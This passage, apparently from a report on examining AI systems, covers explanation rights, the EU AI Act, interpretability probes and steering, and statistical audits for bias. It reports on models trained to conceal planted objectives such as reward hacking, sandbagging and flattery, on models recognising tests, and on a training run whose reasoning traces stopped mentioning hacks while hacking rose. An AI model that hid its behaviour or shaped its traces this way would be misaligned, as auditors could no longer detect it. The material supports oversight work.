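Slack, Hilgard and two of the same colleagues showed that counterfactuals are vulnerable too. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), they trained models whose counterfactuals seemed to require similar-sized changes from different groups. When the input was altered slightly, the same search found much smaller changes that would lead to approval for members of the favoured group. An auditor who looked only at the standard explanations would have judged the models fair.

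An examiner who can read the source code may find a component that detects artificial cases. Without the code, the examiner can compare the model's answers on real records with its answers on artificial ones. But Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore the provider's explanations, because checking them requires querying the model, and an examiner who can do that can instead test the model directly for discrimination, using cases the examiner chooses.

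This is sound advice for an examiner with access to the model, but explanations are probably more useful to everyone else than it implies. The nurse can't query the bank's model, but she knows that she has never missed a payment, which the bank and the examiner don't. A single sentence of explanation, if faithful, is enough for her to spot the error. An explanation also commits the bank to an account of its decision. If an examiner later finds that account false, the finding is evidence about the bank's conduct as well as its software.

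The experiments show what a self-interested provider could do, but they don't measure how often real companies do it. An examiner can limit the provider's choices by requiring it to fix the method, settings and reference group in advance and use them for every applicant. For refusals, the reference group should be people the system approved. The provider could still choose its model, so these rules can't remove the problem entirely.

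Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate in this way, but knew of no research that had tested them in adversarial settings. The final verdict is the place to decide whether an examiner should accept an unreadable model because it is accurate.

### What the law entitles people to know

When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, lawyers were still arguing over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained a right to an explanation. The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It mentions an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that lacks the legal force of the regulation's articles.

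The EU's highest court settled the main question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator had refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

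The agency's explanation therefore contradicted the decision, and anyone could see this without access to the model. An Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that the agency had to give CK a better answer, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation. The explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the score it sent her, it must explain the difference.

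The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring that explanations be faithful. The Court added that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, one that tells a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. But it did not say which changes a company must mention, so a lender in the nurse's case could perhaps comply by telling her about the $110,000 income.

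A different part of the same right might help the nurse more. The Court pointed out that people are separately entitled to see the personal data a company holds about them and check that it is correct. A copy of her data would show 24 missed payments, whichever explanation the lender chose.

Companies can't refuse to explain a decision simply by invoking trade secrets. They must show the allegedly secret information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This lets a court compare the explanation with the real calculation even if the applicant never sees the calculation. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Austrian court still decides CK's own case, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

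These rights may still change. According to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), a draft EU regulation would amend the GDPR, and the European Parliament was still considering it in August 2026. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, Rudl reported in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026).

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made partly by a person. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone can demand an explanation if a deployer relied on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit and hiring, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. The person must also believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the part the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it,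 and an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited because it remains secondary to the GDPR.

It is also unclear how much anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* doesn't list it among the postponed provisions, so it has apparently applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a deployer could argue that none of its systems falls under Article 86.

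The deployer has the duty to explain a decision but may not know what caused it. In the nurse's case, the bank would have to give reasons for a decision whose real cause lies in software it bought from a vendor. It could cite missed payments in good faith even if they were not the cause.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and they can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

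The commentary also lets a lender using a credit-scoring system pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either people who just passed or all applicants. Comparing the nurse with people who just passed would almost certainly identify missed payments as a factor, and she could then reply that she hadn't missed any.

### The AI Airlock exercise

Britain's medical device rules don't specify what an explanation must contain. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces them, studied this in its AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and manufacturers test products together. The pilot received 40 applications, and four products completed it. One of them, OncoFlow, helps the teams of specialists who decide on cancer treatment by extracting the important facts from a patient's medical reports and matching them with treatment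 guidelines.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes the trial, which focused on breast cancer. OncoFlow's developers expected simpler software to be easier to explain and large language models to perform better. They compared a system of hand-written rules, a language model trained further on clinical data, and a combination of the two. They used 9,000 tissue reports and 3,000 radiology reports from Barts Health, a group of London hospitals, and took clinicians' labels as the reference standard.

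The rules could pick out dates and numbers but performed poorly overall because they couldn't connect the features of a tumour with findings elsewhere in a report. The final version, which used a language model, reached up to 90 percent accuracy. In matching patients to treatments, the best configuration found the relevant guidelines 92 percent of the time. The developers had the system retrieve passages from the guidelines and base its suggestions on them. Clinicians can check these passages, although a relevant passage doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

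The developers used SHAP, a variant called SHAP-IQ, and LIME to explain the outputs. In the extraction task, the most influential features were whether the cancer had spread to distant parts of the body and whether it tested positive for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of drugs. In the matching task, LIME gave the most weight to the lymph nodes and the size of the tumour. The developers also had the model write out its reasoning, though such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its output.

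Clinicians reviewed the outputs, and 16 answered a survey about what they wanted from such tools. Twelve said that understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a short summary. Only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without reasons. None wanted the tool to leave out information about its uncertainty.

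On 18 March 2025 the MHRA also held an online workshop with people from the National Health Service, government, universities and industry. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, the participants used OncoFlow to discuss three ways of explaining a system: a written statement of how it works, a step-by-step display of its reasoning, and numerical methods such as SHAP.

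Participants thought a standard template could improve the written statements, which often lacked detail. They liked step-by-step reasoning as a starting point, provided it showed which information was missing. A model that reads only a patient's record may have no information about the patient's preferences or home life. Participants had more doubts about the numerical methods. SHAP and LIME depend on models that themselves need explaining, and the factors they identify may not match how doctors reason. Participants suggested comparing several methods and checking the results against what clinicians find plausible.

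That last suggestion needs caution because any oncologist would agree that the spread of a cancer matters, so an explanation that names it will seem plausible whether or not it determined the output. The MHRA report gives accuracy figures for the software, but no results from removing the named features, repeating the explanations or randomising the model. The exercise therefore produced better evidence about what clinicians want from explanations than about whether OncoFlow's were faithful.

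The readable system performed much worse on free-text medical reports, which also complicates a claim in the workshop report. Earlier MHRA work had called it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate, and readable models may often be no less accurate on tables of numbers.

The participants concluded that regulators need evidence about how the model behaves in general, clinicians need reasons for a particular recommendation, and most patients want a plain account of their options. They favoured a short summary with more detail on request, because too much detail could reduce confidence and too little could encourage blind trust. The MHRA's pilot report recommends that the agency set out high-level expectations for explanations, with examples for each audience. Neither document is formal MHRA guidance, and the pilot did not establish how much explanation is enough.

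## Interpretability: internals and reasoning traces of large models

Examiners can use SHAP and LIME to study a model from outside, and with white-box access they can also study the computation inside it. A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through dozens of layers before it produces each word. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace before they answer. Activations and traces may help examiners test claims that an explanation of a single loan decision could not settle, such as a developer's claim that its model has no hidden objective.

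### Probes, features and interventions

Suppose the nurse's bank now has a language model read applicants' letters and recommend whether to lend. The examiner suspects that the model marks down people who have lived abroad, and the nurse's letter mentions her two years abroad.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. The examiner runs 1,000 letters that mention living abroad and 1,000 that don't through the model, and records the activations h at one layer. A computer then looks for weights w and a constant b that make

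w · h + b

positive for letters that mention living abroad and negative for the others, with as few mistakes as possible. The examiner then tries the probe on new letters.

If the probe classifies 97 percent of the new letters correctly, the activations contain information about living abroad, which is expected because the model has just read it in the letter. The result doesn't show that the model used this information in its recommendation. The probe might just be detecting foreign place names, which the examiner can check with letters that mention holidays abroad but not living there. Probes are more useful for concepts that aren't visible in the text. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, mention probes that detect when a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour is acting on it.

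A probe can find only what the examiner thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder allows a broader search. It is a second network that converts the activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding. The other term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. Because only a few features can be active on a given word, people can often give each one a name, such as "AI regulation", after looking at the texts that activate it most.

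The name given to a feature is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that the same feature may need different interpretations in different contexts, and that activations vary with the kind of text a model processes. If an examiner chose the name by looking at news articles, they need to check it again on loan letters.

An examiner can test whether a feature affects behaviour by changing it. Each feature has a direction d in the model's activations h, and steering replaces h with h + αd while the model runs. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. Suppose the model recommends refusing 60 of 200 applicants who have lived abroad, but refuses only 25 of them when the examiner suppresses the "lived abroad" feature. Suppressing an unrelated feature by the same amount leaves 59 refusals. This is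 good evidence that the feature contributes to refusals, although it might represent gaps in employment, which are common among people who have lived abroad.

The comparison with an unrelated feature matters because steering is "rarely clean", according to *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026). Strong steering can disrupt a model so much that its answers change for reasons unrelated to the feature being tested. The paper presents a way to predict, with little computation, which features will have fewer side effects, but the best predictor differed from model to model.

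Features that correlate with a concept often do not give reliable control over a model's output. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched a model for features that matched given concepts. Several agents found features that separated texts by concept almost perfectly, but very few of those features could reliably steer the model without garbling its output or making it ignore instructions. Researchers also disagree about how well sparse autoencoders work for steering. An earlier benchmark, AxBench, reported that even simple baselines outperformed them, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can outperform simple baselines.

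The examiner could test the bank's model with less work by deleting the sentence about living abroad and running the letter again. Inspecting a model's internals is worth the extra work when nobody knows which input to change, or when the model may behave differently because it detects a test.

Failing to find a concept or behaviour in a model's internals is weak evidence that it is absent. The concept may be active at a layer the examiner didn't record, or spread over many features with no obvious name. A behaviour that appears only in rare situations may leave no sign in the activations from ordinary prompts. To judge how strong the evidence from a failed search is, the examiner needs to know how often the same tools succeed when there is something to find.

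### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by means its developers didn't intend. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found the objective.

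The exercise also produced a technique that auditors still use, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training a model to conceal information mainly affects what it writes as the assistant, so it may reveal that information when it writes as the user. In another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

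Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They made 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each model on either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess.

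The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 percent |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text with no chat format | 58.0 percent |
| Chat, plus writing the user's next message | 53.2 percent |
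| Chat, plus answers whose opening words the auditor chooses | 51.6 percent |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 percent |

The three most successful tools in the table are black-box, and they performed this well only when another model generated a wide variety of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, they were no better than ordinary chat.

White-box tools helped the agent with some target models. They raised its average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that were trained on the invented documents and had the weaker method of preventing confessions. On models with the stronger method, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

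Sparse autoencoders added little overall but made a large difference in one case, where the target model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features related to AI governance, asked the model about policy and found the behaviour in eight. With the best black-box tools it found the behaviour in 15, so it didn't strictly need access to the model's internals.

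In another case, the target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder gave the agent the right evidence, features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the answer. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. An examiner who obtains a confession this way should look for the behaviour in the unsteered model before believing it.

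These success rates can be used to work out what a clean audit is worth. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. The examiner uses a tool that finds such behaviours 58 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. The chance that the model has one is now

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5 percent

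On the targets hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent. At that rate, the examiner's 10 percent falls only to 8 percent.

Even this result probably overstates how well the agent would do in a real examination. An examiner can't list ten different accusations in a report and take credit if one is right, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a model that has no hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and they expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools.

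A newer test suggests that black-box audits work best on models that state their biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answered clinical questions, then gave an auditing agent 15 turns to find each bias. Viewing a readout of the internals used two turns. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often the black-box audit succeeded (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). Black-box tools might therefore do much worse against a model that never mentions its bias, which is when an examiner would most want to examine the internals.

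### Internals in a system card

Developers have started to publish evidence from their models' internals. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected this awareness to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

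Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a number that weakens its own safety case. But according to the post, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The awareness might have made Mythos 5.2 behave better in those transcripts, or it might have affected only trivial choices. The judge's score is also an interpretation of readouts. An examiner could ask Anthropic to suppress the features involved, rerun the same scenarios and report how many of the model's choices changed.

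### Reasoning traces as evidence

Reading a reasoning trace requires access to the text but no special tools. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that monitoring a model's traces can catch reward hacking far more effectively than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. For example, if a model writes in its trace that the tests check only one number, then returns that number without doing the calculation, an examiner who reads the trace knows what to look for in the code.

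But the trace is also text the model generated, and like a post-hoc explanation it may not be faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually look for contradictions in behaviour because a model's internal reasoning is hard to interpret directly. For example, an examiner can ask a model whether river A is longer than river B, and separately whether B is longer than A. If it answers yes both times, with a plausible argument for each, at least one of the arguments is a rationalisation or a mistake. In the paper's tests, models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

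Hint tests allow more control because the researcher creates the cause and checks whether the trace mentions it. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

In a made-up example, a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions. When the researcher repeats the questions without a hint, the model switches to the same answers on 20, so the hints probably account for about 180 of the switches. The trace cites the hint's influence in 72 cases, so the disclosure rate is about 72 out of 180, or 40 percent. Without the repeat run, the researcher would have divided by 200 and got 36 percent. The rate also depends on what counts as a disclosure, because a trace can mention the hint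 without identifying it as a reason for the switch.

Researchers can also edit the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers cut traces short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased the text. If the model gives the same answer after losing most of its trace, it probably didn't need the missing steps. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model was using that part of the trace. The experiments suggest that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A disclosure rate measured on multiple-choice questions therefore can't be assumed to hold for loan letters.

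One study covered in *Lie to Me* found that three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, but the study used only hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader can tell from the trace what the model is doing. A trace can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. Monitorability also varies sharply between model families.

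The examiner also has to decide whether to read the reasoning trace or only the final answer, because the trace might mention a hint that the answer omits. A deployer who sees only the answer would then have less evidence than the provider. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this gap between trace and answer in open-weight reasoning models.

For these reasons, traces are much more useful as evidence of a model's wrongdoing than as evidence that it did nothing wrong. A trace that describes a shortcut, followed by code that takes it, is strong evidence against the model. An examiner who finds no sign of a shortcut in the trace still has to check the code.

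### Google's accidental penalty

A provider's training methods can make a model's reasoning traces less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

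Over the run, the model's use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61 percent. Anyone monitoring the traces for such words would have seen a large improvement. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If hacks rose by the same 26 percent as signs of hacking, every 1,000 hacks at the start would become roughly 1,260 by the end for the same amount of work. The number the model left unmentioned would rise about fourfold, from 112 to 459, while the number it mentioned would fall only 10 percent, from 888 to 801. So most of the 61 percent drop probably came from the model using fewer telltale words, even when it did discuss a hack.

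Google compared this with a similar run in which it had hidden the reasoning. Mentions of hacks stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to Gemini 4 Argon or to other companies' models. But an examiner who relies on traces has good reason to ask whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the traces' content. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

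A model may also be able to shape its traces without such a penalty. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and outsiders didn't know this when Google released the model because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### What the EU's code requests

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most advanced models. Developers that don't sign the code can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the chapter's full text.

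Under the chapter, evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, raw output scores, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators should get the same access, although a provider doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as an earlier one or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. After release, the provider must give some outside evaluators free access to the model and any reasoning traces, but the chapter doesn't mention activations at this stage.

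The chapter contains no instruction to use this access for interpretability. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, attempts to provoke harmful outputs and models with planted behaviours, but not probes or sparse autoencoders. However, providers can support the validity of an evaluation with reasoning traces that are legible and representative of the model's "inner workings". They should also tell the EU's AI Office about changes that affect safeguards, for example if a new model's reasoning is harder to read.

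A less prominent provision, directly relevant to Google's accident, requires providers to describe the limitations of their safety measures. The chapter gives the example of training on bad behaviour in a way that makes later instances harder to identify. A signatory that penalised incriminating traces in a covered model would therefore have to explain how this affected the traces' usefulness as evidence.

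Regulators could go further and require evidence from internals. The best reason is that some claims are hard to test otherwise. If a provider claims that its model behaves well for the right reasons, and the model can recognise a test, more black-box testing may only produce more good behaviour. Regular use of this evidence would also give researchers the records they need to improve the methods. METR's pilot assessment with four competing companies suggests that access to reasoning traces, at least, is practical.

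Critics can reply that the methods are too immature for a regulator to rely on. In the AuditBench comparison, white-box tools often performed worse than cheaper black-box ones and sometimes misled the auditor. A legal requirement could lead companies to run a probe, find nothing and present the result as evidence that the model is safe. Meeting the requirement would also take time away from tests with known error rates, and wider access to internals gives thieves more opportunities to steal the model.

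These objections count heavily against requiring a model to pass an interpretability test, since nobody could say what a pass showed. They count much less against requiring that qualified evaluators get access and that their findings be reported. For any result based on a model's internals, a regulator could also ask how often the method finds behaviours that researchers have planted and how often it raises a false alarm on models without them.

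If an incriminating reasoning trace led automatically to a fine, the easiest way for a company to avoid fines would be to train its models until the traces looked innocent, and Google's accident suggests that the models would still take the shortcuts. It would be safer for the regulator to base penalties on what the model did, and to require companies to keep the traces, show them to evaluators and disclose any training that acted on them.

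## Inspecting outputs: records, samples and paired tests

A regulator has to establish what a company's model did before penalising the company for it. In the nurse's case, an examiner could do this by comparing the stored application with her real credit file. If the bank had kept only the word "refused", nobody could have seen the twenty-four false missed payments.

### What a record has to contain

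An examiner who checks an output months later should be able to run the case again and either get the same result or find out why it differs. Suppose a retailer uses an AI tool to screen job applications, and a rejected applicant complains. To run that application through the tool again, the examiner needs information from the retailer's records.

| Item | In the retailer's case | Problem if it is missing |
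|---|---|---|
| Input | The application, before and after any conversion by the software | Faults in data preparation stay hidden |
| Version | The release of the tool and of any model inside it | The examiner may test a different model from the one that made the decision |
| Settings | The cutoff, any written instructions to the model, and how much its answers may vary | The examiner can't repeat the decision |
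| Output | The score and the recommendation | There is nothing to check |
| Tool actions | Searches the system ran, messages it sent and the replies | A system's final summary may leave out what it did on the way |
| Human override | Who changed the recommendation, and why | The tool's errors look the same as the recruiter's |
| Time | The date and time of each step | The examiner can't match the decision to a version |

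Times can also show that a person didn't review the decisions they approved. A recruiter who approved 300 rejections in ten minutes had two seconds for each and can't have read them.

Products can also change without a new name. CyberScoop reported that, between two rounds of a study of election answers, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for election queries in a browser's private mode and provided only links. After that, anyone checking the first round's answers would have needed saved copies.

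*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of effective logging among the organisational obstacles to auditing AI. Even a well-kept log may leave out a class of cases. If the retailer's software logs only the applications that reach a recruiter, the log contains no automatic rejections, which are the decisions most likely to draw complaints. An examiner can look for such gaps by comparing the number of log entries with an independent count, such as the number of confirmation emails the retailer sent to applicants.

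### Logging duties and privacy

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. These duties apply to hiring and credit systems from December 2027.

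The Act specifies in detail what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have much more freedom to decide which events to log. A hiring tool that logs only errors, updates and times of use might comply, even though an examiner couldn't rerun an application from those logs.

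Six months is also rather short for someone who learns of a problem late. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months.

Privacy law, however, limits record-keeping. Under the GDPR, organisations may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and may keep it only as long as that purpose requires. A hiring tool's logs contain applicants' work histories. A retailer using such a tool could replace names with codes, store the key separately, keep full records until the deadline for complaints has passed, and then keep only a random sample.

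But removing too much from the records would destroy the evidence. If the tool reacts to applicants' names, an examiner can't discover this from records without names. The retailer may also have no record of applicants' race, which examiners need to compare groups. EU law protects data on race especially strictly, although the AI Act allows some use of it, under safeguards, to detect bias.

### Choosing which records to read

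A retailer with 100,000 decisions a year can't have experts review them all, but they can review a random sample. Every record has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate in the whole log. The earlier arithmetic for test cases without a failure also applies here.

Random samples often miss rare events. In one week of September 2026, users asked Claude who or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of a sample of US conversations, according to an Anthropic spokesman quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain one such request on average, and more than a third of samples that size would contain none.

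An examiner can instead sample more heavily where errors seem likely or harmful. Suppose 2,000 of the retailer's 100,000 decisions involve a complaint, an override or a score close to the cutoff. The examiner reads 150 of these and finds 30 errors, or 20 percent, then reads 150 of the other 98,000 and finds three, or 2 percent. The sample contains 33 errors in 300 records, but it would be wrong to report a rate of 11 percent, because the examiner chose half the records from a group that makes up only 2 percent of the log. The correct estimate weights each group by its real share:

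0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.36 percent

That figure is imprecise because most of it comes from three errors in the larger group. With three errors in 150 records, the true error rate among ordinary decisions could plausibly be from 0.4 to 6 percent.

Risk-weighted sampling also depends on the examiner's idea of what is risky. Nobody at the nurse's bank thought that a gap in a credit file was a warning sign, so a sample based on the bank's warning signs could have missed every case like hers. This is a good reason to also examine some records that nobody suspects.

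### Grading the outputs

Someone then has to decide whether each output was right. For the retailer, experienced recruiters could grade the applications without seeing the tool's recommendation, since people who see an answer first tend to be swayed by it. Two recruiters should grade some of the same applications. If they often disagree, the written hiring criteria may be too vague for anyone to say the tool was wrong.

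Expert time is expensive, so examiners increasingly have a language model grade the outputs and check a sample of its grades against human ones. Suppose a recruiter and a grading model both review 200 of the tool's decisions. The recruiter finds 20 errors. The model catches 14 of these, misses six, and marks six correct decisions as errors.

They agree on 188 of 200 decisions, or 94 percent. That sounds excellent, but a grader that approved everything would agree with the recruiter 90 percent of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

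κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both graders mark 10 percent of decisions as errors, so by chance they would agree in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 percent of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the grader that approves everything would score.

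The grading model in this example also finds 20 errors, the same total as the recruiter, because its misses and false alarms happen to cancel out. With a better hiring tool, they wouldn't. If only 2 percent of its decisions were wrong, the same grader would catch 70 percent of the errors and wrongly mark about 3.3 percent of the correct decisions as errors. It would therefore report an error rate of about 4.7 percent. An examiner therefore has to repeat the check against humans when the system or the kind of case changes. A grader built on the same model as the system it grades warrants extra suspicion, because both may make the same mistakes.

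### Comparing groups of applicants

Some faults cannot be seen in any single record. Each of the retailer's rejections might look defensible even if the tool rejects far more women than men.

Suppose 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women pass the retailer's screening tool. The selection rates are 30 and 21 percent, and the ratio between them is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. This is below the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disproportionately excludes that group.

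The gap might still be chance. To find out how likely that is, the examiner assumes that the tool passes men and women at the same underlying rate, and estimates that rate from everyone together: 102 of 400, or 25.5 percent. The difference between the groups, divided by its standard error, is

z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √[0.255 × 0.745 × (1/200 + 1/200)] = 0.09 / 0.0436 = 2.06

If the underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 4 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.04). With half the sample, 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio is still 0.70, but z falls to 1.46 and p rises to about 0.14.

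| | 200 men, 200 women | 100 men, 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| p | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 95 percent interval for the ratio | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.43 to 1.14 |

The retailer couldn't cite the smaller sample as proof that its tool is fair, because the data would also fit a tool that passes women at less than half the rate of men. The p-value of 0.04 isn't decisive either. A standard correction for small samples raises it to 0.051, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the test behind it checks whether the two rates are equal, not whether their ratio is below 0.80. At the same selection rates, the examiner would need about 1,300 men and 1,300 women for the whole confidence interval to fall below 0.80.

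In very large samples, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If 30 percent of 20,000 men and 29 percent of 20,000 women pass, p is about 0.03, although the ratio of the pass rates is 0.97. An examiner should report the ratio with its confidence interval and the underlying counts.

In April 2025 an executive order directed US federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the legal theory behind the rule. The arithmetic is still as useful as before to private plaintiffs and cities.

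### Changing one attribute

The ratio doesn't show why fewer women pass. Perhaps more of them applied for jobs with stricter requirements. In a paired test, the examiner changes one attribute of an application and holds everything else constant.

The examiner resubmits each of the 200 women's applications with a man's name and pronouns. The number that pass rises from 42 to 54, because 14 applications change from fail to pass and two change from pass to fail. If the name and pronouns made no difference, changes would be equally likely in both directions, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur only 0.4 percent of the time. Comparing the two pass rates as though they came from different people would have given a p-value of 0.16. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because each application serves as its own comparison.

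Men had 18 more passes than women, and changing names and pronouns accounts for about 12 of these. The other six might come from differences in qualifications, or from other signs of sex that the examiner left in, such as a women's college or a netball team. Removing all of these signs could also change the qualifications. Names also suggest age, class and ethnicity, so it makes sense to use several names for each group.

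A language model's answers can vary even when the input doesn't, so the examiner should also resubmit some applications unchanged to measure how often the result changes. Transluce used the same paired design to test frontier models, varying only the user's apparent identity. Asking the same question in two languages is also a paired test, and ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) examined how chatbots' answers to election questions differed between languages.

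A tool can pass a paired test and still do harm. Suppose it rejects everyone with a two-year career gap. It would pass because it treats both versions of every application alike. But if more women than men have such gaps, it would reject more women, and only the comparison of selection rates would reveal this. A retailer that publishes only one of the two tests therefore gives incomplete evidence about whether its tool does harm.

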